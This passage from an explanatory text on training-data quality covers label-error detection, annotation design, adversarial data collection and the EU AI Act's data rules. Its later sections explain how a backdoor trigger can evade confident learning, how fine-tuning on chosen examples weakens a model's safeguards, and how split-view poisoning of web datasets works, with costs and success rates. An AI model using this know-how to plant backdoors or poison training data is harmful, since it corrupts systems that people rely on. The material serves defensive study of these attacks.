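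Separate thresholds help when the model is more confident about one category than another. If abusive comments are rare, the filter might give even typical ones only a 0.4 probability of being abusive. A comment labelled "acceptable" that gets a 0.45 probability of being abusive then counts as possibly mislabelled, even though the filter still rates "acceptable" as more likely.

Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds exactly the wrong labels if the predictions are accurate enough and the chance of an error depends only on the correct category. It can fail completely when the second condition does not hold. The newspaper's annotators labelled 60 per cent of the comments that quote an insult "abusive", although all were acceptable. A model that predicts the labels as well as possible gives each of these comments a 60 per cent probability of "abusive". If it is certain about all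 the other comments, the thresholds are about 0.91 for "abusive" and 0.97 for "acceptable", so the method flags none of the wrong labels. Ranking examples by the model's confidence in their labels would do harm here, because the model gives the correct labels on these comments a probability of 0.4 and the wrong ones 0.6.

The estimated error rates also depend on assumptions, because annotators' mistakes and real overlap between categories can produce the same labels. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by assuming that a weighted sum of known features determines the odds of each category.

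Results on real data are mixed. The crowd workers confirmed 88 per cent of the suspected label errors in newsgroup posts but only 20 per cent of those in CIFAR-10. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the errors this method picked out in CIFAR-10 did not match those people recognised. Some of the pictures the method wrongly flagged were unusual, such as an aeroplane seen from inside the cockpit.

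### Following an example through training

Networks tend to learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so an example that the network gets right only late in training may be mislabelled. The area under the margin, or AUM, turns this into a score:

AUM = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> [*p*<sub>*t*</sub>(recorded label) − highest *p*<sub>*t*</sub> of any other label]

Here *T* is the number of checkpoints at which the builders examine the model, and *p*<sub>*t*</sub> is the probability it gives a label at checkpoint *t*. Suppose there are two categories and three checkpoints. An easy example whose label gets probabilities of 0.8, 0.95 and 0.99 has an AUM of 0.83. One that the network has to memorise might get 0.1, 0.3 and 0.95, for an AUM of −0.10. The network ends up confident about both, so it would be hard to tell them apart from the final probabilities.

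Models are often underconfident about rare categories, which makes correct examples of those categories look suspicious. In a benchmark from November 2025, Chibane and colleagues tested whether calibration helps. This means adjusting a model's probabilities so that, for instance, about 80 per cent of the examples it rates at 0.8 really belong to the category. They removed the least trusted examples from 19 datasets, trained a new classifier on the rest and measured its loss on correct labels. This is how often calibrating by isotonic regression, one of two methods they tried, changed the result:

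| Detector | Basis of the score | Better | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUM | Margin averaged over training | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| CleanLab | Average confidence of models that have not trained on the example | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Consensus | Share of such models that predict the label | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Small Loss | Loss after training | 14 | 2 | 3 |

Calibration helped in 54 of 76 comparisons, but the gain varied widely. On Yelp reviews, cleaning with ordinary AUM left accuracy at 69 per cent, the same as no cleaning, while the calibrated version raised it to 86 per cent, as high as removing all the mislabelled examples and no others. On a tennis dataset, none of the methods made any difference.

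In one dataset of text messages, about a tenth were spam. The five labels that ordinary AUM ranked as most suspect were all "spam", and three of them were correct. After calibration, three of the five most suspect labels were real errors, including two spam messages labelled legitimate. Calibration started to help with a few dozen examples, even if some of their labels were wrong. But Chibane and colleagues used simple linear classifiers and chose their settings with a correctly labelled validation set, which many builders don't have.

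### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a single training example affects the model's answer to a particular test example. Koh and Liang applied the idea to modern machine learning in 2017. The score is

influence = *g*<sub>test</sub>ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*<sub>train</sub>

where *g*<sub>test</sub> and *g*<sub>train</sub> are the gradients of the loss on the two examples. *H* is a matrix describing how the training loss curves around the current parameters. A positive score means that the training example helps with the test example. Divided by the number of training examples, the score approximates how much the test loss would rise if the builders deleted the training example and retrained. A training example with strongly negative scores on many trusted test examples is a good candidate for a wrong label.

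*H* has a row and a column for every parameter, so for a model with a billion parameters it has a billion billion entries. Researchers therefore approximate *H* or leave it out. Reddy and colleagues leave it out, compress the gradients and use only the last four blocks of the network. This let them score 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight high-end processors.

Reddy and colleagues looked for examples that make a language model less safe, rather than for wrong labels. They cite earlier work in which fine-tuning a model on just 100 harmless-looking examples, chosen by their gradients, raised the success rate of attacks on its safeguards to over 70 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for 100 random examples. When they removed the fifth of their own dataset whose gradients best matched those of unsafe answers, one kind of attack succeeded up to 22 per cent less often, and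 the model kept most of its abilities. Builders can therefore use gradients to find effects that are not visible in the text, if they have examples of the behaviour they want to avoid.

### Deleting the hardest 5 per cent

Apart from influence functions, these detectors all look for labels that are hard for a model to predict. Mislabelled examples have such labels, but so do ambiguous examples, rare examples and counterexamples to a shortcut.

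Deleting the examples with the highest loss can remove correctly labelled ones that the model needs. Suppose a model classifies the 1,000 correctly labelled photographs of cows and camels, 50 of them counterexamples, only by their background, and gives the usual animal a probability of 95 per cent. Its loss is 0.05 on each of the 950 ordinary pictures and 3.0 on each of the 50 counterexamples. Deleting the 5 per cent with the highest loss removes every counterexample and nothing else. The background rule then fits the remaining data perfectly, and if the builders clean the test set in the same way, it will score 100 per cent there too.

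Confident learning would make the same mistake. The model gives every cow on sand a 0.95 probability of being a camel, which is above the threshold of about 0.91 for each animal, so the method would flag all 50 counterexamples. Calibration does not help because the model's probabilities already match the data, in which 95 per cent of the animals on sand are camels. Real networks separate the examples less neatly, but the early-stopped network trained on Waterbirds also misclassified most of the training pictures in its worst group, so a score based on early training would rank them as suspicious.

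Now suppose that ten of the ordinary pictures are also mislabelled. These have the same loss of 3.0, so the list of suspects contains ten errors and 50 counterexamples. Deleting all 60 would ruin the dataset, because the counterexamples expose the shortcut. A person who reviews the list can find all ten errors by checking 60 pictures instead of 1,000, and will also see the 50 counterexamples.

### Why rare examples are worth memorising

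Rare examples create a similar problem even without a shortcut. Vitaly Feldman, a computer scientist, argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) that a learner may have to memorise rare examples to reach the best possible accuracy. His argument concerns long-tailed data, in which many kinds of input are each rare but together make up a large share of the data.

Suppose half of the newspaper's comments belong to 10,000 equally rare kinds, and that knowing the correct label for one kind doesn't help predict the label for another. In a training set of 10,000 comments, about 3,030 of these kinds will appear exactly once, and they will make up about 15 per cent of future comments. A filter that memorises the single example of each kind will label those comments correctly, while one that ignores single examples has to guess, which lowers its overall accuracy by about 7.6 percentage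 points if the two labels are equally likely.

Memorising helps even when some labels are wrong. If 5 per cent of the single examples are mislabelled, the filter still gains about 6.8 points by memorising all of them. With only one example of a kind, neither the filter nor a cleaning tool can tell a mistake from a correct label on something unusual. Memorising helps less when rare kinds share features with common ones, because the model can then classify some rare kinds without having seen an example. This is often the case for a model with extensive earlier training.

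### Delete, relabel, down-weight or review

Builders who have a list of suspects can do several things with it, and the result depends on what each suspect really is:

| The suspect is | Delete it | Use the model's label | Reduce its weight | Have people review it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slip | Removes the error | Usually corrects the error | Limits the harm | Usually corrects the error |
| Ambiguous | Hides the disagreement | Replaces a judgement with a guess | Partly hides the disagreement | Can record the disagreement |
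| Rare but correct | May lose the only example | May create an error | Weakens the example | Usually keeps the label |
| A counterexample | Removes evidence against the shortcut | Creates evidence for the shortcut | Weakens that evidence | Usually keeps the label |

Deleting suspect examples takes little effort, and it can be the best choice when the dataset is large and most of the suspect labels are accidental errors. Relabelling keeps the dataset at its full size but does the most damage when the model is wrong. In the animal example, it would turn the 50 counterexamples into 50 more pictures that fit the background rule.

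Reducing the weight of hard examples is less drastic, but it conflicts with group DRO, which raises the weight of groups with high loss. Builders can't tell from the loss alone which treatment an example needs.

Reviewing suspicious examples takes extra time, but much less than reviewing the whole dataset. Crowd workers spent about five seconds on each ImageNet picture, so having five workers check each of the 5,440 suspicious pictures would take about 38 hours in total, compared with about 350 hours for all 50,000. Quick reviewers also make mistakes. Crowd workers accepted the algorithm's alternative label for 25 per cent of the suspicious pictures. Experts, who spent 67 seconds on each picture, accepted it for 18 per cent of the same pictures and more often decided that neither label fitted.

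A review can also mistake a reasonable minority opinion for an error. In *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025) criticise methods that collect new labels on the assumption that any disagreement is error. They also point out that people reason in a circle when they take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use its supposed subjectivity to decide how much of the disagreement is error. They credit Weber-Genzel and others with one solution, in which annotators explain their labels and then judge in a second round whether the explanations are valid. The builders can keep a minority label as part of a soft label if a valid explanation supports it.

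### Poison that looks typical

An attacker can exploit the assumption that bad examples are hard to predict. Suppose the newspaper's training data include 40 abusive comments that contain the trigger "quillap" and are labelled "acceptable". If the builders hold back a quarter of the data and train the model on the rest, about 30 of these comments will be in the part used for training. If those are enough to teach the model the backdoor, it will confidently predict "acceptable" for the ten or so held back. Those predictions match the planted labels, so confident learning does not list the comments as likely errors.

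A person who read one of the 40 comments would see that its label was wrong, but the list of suspects would not lead anyone to it. A random check of 1,000 comments out of 100,000 would miss all 40 about two-thirds of the time. With clean-label poison, even a careful reader would approve the label. Influence functions could trace the backdoor to the training examples that caused it, but only if the builders already had an input containing the trigger to use as the test example. These tools, like the filters that remove outliers, work best against faults that nobody designed to evade them.

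### Language models as auditors

Language models can read an example and give a reason for doubting its label, so they don't have to rely only on how hard the label is to predict. Epoch AI used them to help check FrontierMath, and its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed that most of the flags were valid but waited for a thorough human review before publishing new scores. The June correction covered 42 per cent of the problems, so it must have included some that were not flagged in May.

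This is encouraging for mathematics, where an expert can check the model's objection, but it does not give the false alarm rate or show how many errors both the models and the reviewers missed. OpenAI has used a similar approach on SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended in place of SWE-bench Verified. Its pipeline flagged likely flaws in the tasks by examining models' attempts and the records of their failures. Models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, so faulty tasks could explain a growing share of the remaining failures.

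A language model is less reliable at checking labels when nobody can test its objections against a proof or a working program. If it classifies "you muppet" as not abusive, that is only another judgement, and it may share a bias with the model that wrote the original labels. It can also miss harm that is not apparent from the text. In experiments by Reddy and colleagues, removing examples selected by their gradients protected models better than removing those that a language model judged unsafe. The examples selected by gradients included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic problems told as stories, which a language model judging them one at a time would have little reason to reject.

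## Collecting examples and protecting a dataset

The newspaper can avoid some of this cleaning by deciding before training how many people label each comment, which comments they see, and who can change the files afterwards.

### More votes or more comments

Suppose its annotators choose the right label 80 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority of three is then right 89.6 per cent of the time, and a majority of five 94.2 per cent. But each extra vote on one comment is a vote the newspaper can't spend on another. Diochnos's formula for random label errors gives a rough price. With 1,000 candidate rules, a target error of 10 per cent and a 5 per cent chance of missing it, these numbers are enough:

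| Votes per comment | Majority is right | Comments | Votes in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 5,890 | 5,890 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 3,380 | 10,140 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 2,710 | 13,550 |

If only the votes cost money, collecting one vote per input is cheapest. If the inputs are expensive too, as medical scans are, collecting several votes per input can be cheaper. By this formula, three votes per input cost less overall than one when an input costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a vote.

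The formula is a worst-case bound, but an experiment on real votes supports the same conclusion. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) compared ways of allocating a fixed annotation budget to predict how a panel of annotators would vote. Spreading the votes over many items beat concentrating them on a few in all 15 comparisons, 14 of them by a statistically significant margin. Further votes on the same item also helped, but by less each time. On IEMOCAP, a collection of conversations labelled for emotion, the first additional vote reduced the prediction loss by 0.583 and the second by 0.221. The paper does not present spreading votes widely as a rule for every project.

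But with only one vote per comment, the newspaper can't tell how often its annotators disagree. It could pay for one vote on most comments and ten votes on each of a few hundred chosen at random.

Extra votes don't help when annotators share a misconception, and extra examples can help just as little if nobody checks them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes adding 12 million unchecked pairs of chatbot answers to a smaller starting set of human preferences. The reward model hardly improved, but it improved steadily when people and models selected and checked the added pairs. The human part took fewer than 20 annotators about nine months, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents per pair.

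### Instructions, test questions and individual votes

Annotators make mistakes for different reasons, which may need different remedies. Chew and colleagues illustrate this with a fact-checking task. An annotator without medical knowledge labels a true claim about vitamin D and bone fractures "false" both times. Another annotator labels a claim about Venus correctly once and wrongly the next time, perhaps from tiredness. Asking again can reveal the second kind of mistake, but catching the first requires an annotator who knows more.

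Written instructions help when annotators disagree because nobody told them what the newspaper wants. An instruction such as "publish comments that quote an insult to object to it" would prevent the systematic error that taught the filter the wrong rule, but only if somebody anticipates the case. Instructions can also make annotators agree on "you muppet", but only because the newspaper has picked an answer.

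The newspaper can also use test questions, as ChaosNLI did. Suppose it mixes 20 comments with known labels into the ordinary work and sets the pass mark at 15. Someone who guesses between two labels passes about 2 per cent of the time, and someone who is right 90 per cent of the time passes about 99 per cent of the time. This is a good check on carelessness, but it does not catch an annotator who mislabels every quoted insult if none of the 20 comments quotes one. If the people who write the answer key have the same misconception, the key will contain it too.

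If the newspaper stores each vote with an identifier for the annotator, it can also give reliable people more weight. Suppose three annotators are right 90, 60 and 60 per cent of the time. Their majority is right only 79.2 per cent of the time, so the newspaper would do better to follow the best annotator alone. If their errors are independent, the ideal weight for an annotator with accuracy *a* is

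ln(*a* / (1 − *a*))

which is 2.2 for the best annotator and 0.4 for each of the others. The two weaker annotators together can't outvote the stronger one. A model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates the annotators' reliability and the correct labels together, from the votes alone. Without known answers, though, it has to judge reliability largely by agreement. If most annotators share a misconception, the one who is right will look unreliable.

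Individual votes are more useful with a record of how the work was organised. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of how annotators' backgrounds and the wording of items affect labels, found that none of the datasets it assessed recorded which items were given to annotators together as a batch. Without that record, it is harder to separate annotators' habits from the peculiarities of the items they received. The paper supports collecting many votes per item but warns that the cost should not exclude research groups with little money.

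### Labelling examples near the boundary

In active learning, the model helps choose which examples people label. The builders train a model on the labels they have, use it to select unlabelled examples that should be informative, get labels for those, and train again. They often select the examples the model is least certain about, which are usually near its decision boundary.

In a simple case, choosing which comments to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose every comment has a score between 0 and 1, and comments above some unknown threshold are abusive. Labelling ten comments chosen at random narrows the threshold down to about 17 per cent of the range on average. If the builders instead always ask about a comment in the middle of the remaining range, each answer halves that range, and ten answers narrow the threshold down to about 0.1 per cent of the original range.

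Wrong answers do more harm here than in a random sample, because one mistake sends the search to the wrong side of the threshold. If annotators are right 80 per cent of the time, the chance that all ten answers are right is only 11 per cent. Taking the majority of five votes on each comment raises it to 55 per cent. So repeated votes may be worth buying for the few comments on which the search depends, even though they were a poor use of money on randomly chosen comments.

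Gruber and colleagues list three assumptions that active learning often makes: each example has a single correct label, the annotator always supplies it, and all examples cost the same to label. The first assumption is especially doubtful near the boundary, where ambiguous comments such as "you muppet" are likely to fall. A system that keeps requesting labels for them may spend much of its budget on comments that have no single correct label. Gruber and colleagues propose selecting the annotator as well as the example, so that the labels cover different points of view, and storing the answers as probabilities where a single label does not fit.

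Another weakness is that the model's uncertainty depends on the rule it has learned, so a model that recognises cows by the grass will select pictures with patchy grass for labelling. Methods such as DivDis avoid this by choosing pictures on which two rules disagree.

People can also concentrate on checking the labels that a language model probably got wrong. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a model labels the data, and then a critic, which can be the same model, picks out the labels people should check. If 15 per cent of the labels are wrong, people using a perfect critic would need to check only that 15 per cent. When GPT-4o was tested as a critic of its own labels, it missed some errors, and the classifiers trained on the result were slightly worse. A further 10 per cent of human checking nearly closed the gap on four of six datasets and reduced it on the other two. To decide how much checking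 to plan for, builders first have to measure how often the machine is wrong, which requires a sample of trustworthy labels.

### Pairs that differ in what should matter

Builders can write counterexamples themselves rather than wait for them to turn up. They take a labelled example and make a small change that should alter its label. For example, "You are an idiot" becomes "You are not an idiot". Both comments contain one listed insult, so a filter that only counts insults will label them the same and get one wrong.

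*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) calls a group of such neighbouring examples a contrast set. A model is consistent on a set if it labels every member correctly:

*h*(*x*) = *y* for every example (*x*, *y*) in the set

Paired examples test for a shortcut much more strictly than ordinary accuracy does. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" was right on 95 per cent of the photographs in a set that included a few counterexamples. But if an editor replaces each cow with a camel and keeps the background, the rule gives both pictures the same label and fails every pair.

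Scattered mistakes can also lower the score, so a low score does not prove that a model uses a shortcut. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors, gets all four members of a set right only 66 per cent of the time. Looking at which members the model gets wrong helps to distinguish a shortcut from scattered mistakes.

Pairs are also useful for training, as long as the editing doesn't introduce a new shortcut. If the newspaper's staff always make an abusive comment acceptable by adding "not", a filter can learn that "not" means acceptable. A pair also tests only the distinction its writer had in mind. An editor who hasn't noticed the grass has no reason to change the animal while keeping the background the same.

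### Searching for a model's failures

Researchers can also find informative examples by paying people to fool the model. Nie, Williams and colleagues did this in *Adversarial NLI* (2019) for the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a text. A crowd worker received a text and a target label, such as "definitely incorrect", and tried to write a statement that fitted the label but that the model would get wrong. Other people then checked the statements that fooled the model. The researchers added the new examples to the training data, trained a stronger model and repeated the process, for a total of three rounds. Workers had up to five tries in the first round and ten in the later ones.

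These are the accuracies of BERT, the model that the workers attacked in the first round. Guessing would score 33 per cent on the three new test sets:

| Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| With round 1 added | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% | 91.3% | 86.3% |
| With rounds 1 and 2 added | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% | 90.9% | 86.3% |
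| With all three rounds added | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% | 90.9% | 85.6% |

The first score is zero by design, because that test set contains only statements that had fooled BERT. Overall accuracy on the new test sets rose from 19.8 to 50.5 per cent. But each round's examples raised accuracy on the tests from later rounds by at most about 4 percentage points, and accuracy on the two older datasets did not improve. Builders who tested only on the older datasets would have concluded that the new examples did not help.

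The kind of example mattered more than the number. When Nie and colleagues replaced some ordinary examples with adversarial ones and kept the total the same, the accuracy of a stronger model called RoBERTa rose from 48.0 to 73.3 per cent on the first round's development set, a separate set for comparing models. On special tests, adding adversarial examples raised its accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1 to 80.6 per cent but left it at about 62 per cent on negation. Workers had often used numbers to fool the models, so the added examples may have covered numerical reasoning better than negation.

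The new data may also contain shortcuts. A version of RoBERTa that saw only the statements scored 46.3 per cent in round 2 and 42.8 per cent in round 3, almost as much as the version that also read the texts. Nie and colleagues attribute the small difference mainly to the difficulty of the tests, but acknowledge that the wording of some statements still reveals their labels.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried a similar search on a task where it wanted no failures. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to block any story continuation in which a character was injured. Contractors looked for injuries that the classifier would let through, first by hand and later with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. A language model also paraphrased the contractors' early successful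 attacks. The researchers added about 18,900 examples from these attacks and removed the same number of ordinary ones, keeping the training set at 166,210 examples.

Contractors using the tool needed an average of 13 minutes to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 to 44 minutes. The final classifier was no better on ordinary stories, where each classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injuries and blocked about a quarter of the harmless continuations.

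A test on 2,447 injuries can't establish very high reliability. Even if a classifier missed none of them, its true miss rate could be about 0.12 per cent. The testers would need about 30,000 injuries with no misses to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000.

Redwood later judged its first announcement too positive. In *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project*, published in September 2022, its researchers report that one of them took about 40 minutes to come up with a passage in which a man's eyes explode and he dies, which the final classifier gave a 0.10 per cent chance of containing an injury. Redwood had asked the contractors to push the classifier's score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, and the classifier had few blatant ones to learn from. The researchers also suspect that the classifier partly learned to recognise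 the style of the attacks.

Redwood's researchers suggest rewarding contractors for finding blatant failures and retraining after each small batch, so that contractors can't keep using the same trick. They do not think the project proves that the approach fails, because the classifier was small and they think some of their own choices were mistakes. The SpuriVerse researchers had more success in 2025, when training on synthetic examples of known shortcuts roughly doubled a model's accuracy on questions about pictures. But they tested average accuracy, not the rare failures that Redwood wanted to eliminate.

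### Files that change after collection

Careful labelling doesn't protect a dataset if someone can replace the inputs later. Many large image datasets contain only captions and web addresses, because storing the pictures would be expensive or raise privacy and copyright problems. Users download the pictures themselves, sometimes years after the builders collected the addresses. If a website's domain name has expired, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses.

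Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call this split-view poisoning. They calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for $60. To find out whether people still downloaded such datasets, they bought some of the expired domains, served no pictures and recorded the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

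The attacker can't change the captions, but can still succeed by replacing pictures whose captions already suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 such pictures in a private copy of the dataset. This was 0.00025 per cent of the data, and it made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. They looked for signs that anyone had already carried out such an attack and found none.

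Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but many training sets use snapshots of the site, which can preserve it. At the time of the study, these snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied the articles in a predictable order. An attacker could edit an article shortly before it was copied, and the snapshot would keep the edit even if a volunteer removed it minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated that this could work for 6.5 per cent of English articles. A real attacker would probably manage less, because the estimate doesn't account for limits on how fast one person can edit or bans on abusive accounts.

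Their fix for image datasets is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. In practice, the code changes whenever the file does. The builders publish a hash for each picture, and the download program discards any picture whose hash doesn't match. Six datasets adopted this after the researchers contacted their maintainers.

The check also discards many harmless pictures. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Websites may resize or recompress a picture without changing what it shows. A more tolerant kind of hash would allow those changes, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture that also passes the check.

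For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying the articles in random order over 24 hours. Vandalism lasts about 2.5 hours on average, so this would protect about 89.5 per cent of articles from an edit made at a random time. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. They estimated that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits that moderators catch from 50 to 90 per cent. Neither measure helps against an edit that moderators don't recognise as malicious.

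### Records of origin and limits on contributors

A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since the builders recorded the hash, so a file that was poisoned from the start will pass. The newspaper also needs to record where each comment came from, who labelled it, when, and under which version of the instructions. If it later discovers that an annotator was dishonest, it can remove that person's labels and retrain without discarding everyone else's work.

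Assigning comments at random is another cheap precaution, because it stops a dishonest annotator from picking out the ones that would move the boundary.

The newspaper can also limit how many examples it takes from any one account or website. A few hundred documents can be enough to create a backdoor however large the dataset is, so the limit should be a fixed number rather than a percentage. With a limit of 20 comments per account, an attacker who needs 250 has to control at least 13 accounts. That is easy for someone who can create accounts automatically, so the limit works best where new accounts are expensive or slow to obtain. The limit also makes the newspaper discard some comments from its most active honest readers.

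Carlini and colleagues mention a related idea for data from the open web, trusting a picture and caption only if the same pair appears on many websites. An attacker would then need to control many sites, but rare, correct material often appears in only one place and would be excluded too.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these practices a legal duty for systems that it classes as high-risk. *Article 10*, as amended in July 2026 and published by the European Commission, requires suitable management of training, validation and test data, including where the data came from and how people labelled and cleaned them. Providers must also examine the data for harmful biases and gaps. They must state their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which comes close to stating the intended rule.

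The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose. The Commission's summary of the article, which is not legally binding, omits "to the best extent possible" and calls for data free of errors. Recital 67, an explanatory passage in the Act that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, applies this standard to datasets "including the labels".

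Article 10 sets no maximum error rate or minimum number of annotators. It also doesn't define what counts as an error when careful annotators disagree, so a provider has to justify its own treatment of ambiguous examples.

In Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, which predates the 2026 amendments, Article 15(5) requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that use data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, or adversarial examples. It doesn't specify techniques, so hashes, contributor limits and adversarial training are possible ways to comply but aren't required.

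These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics. The new date is 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.
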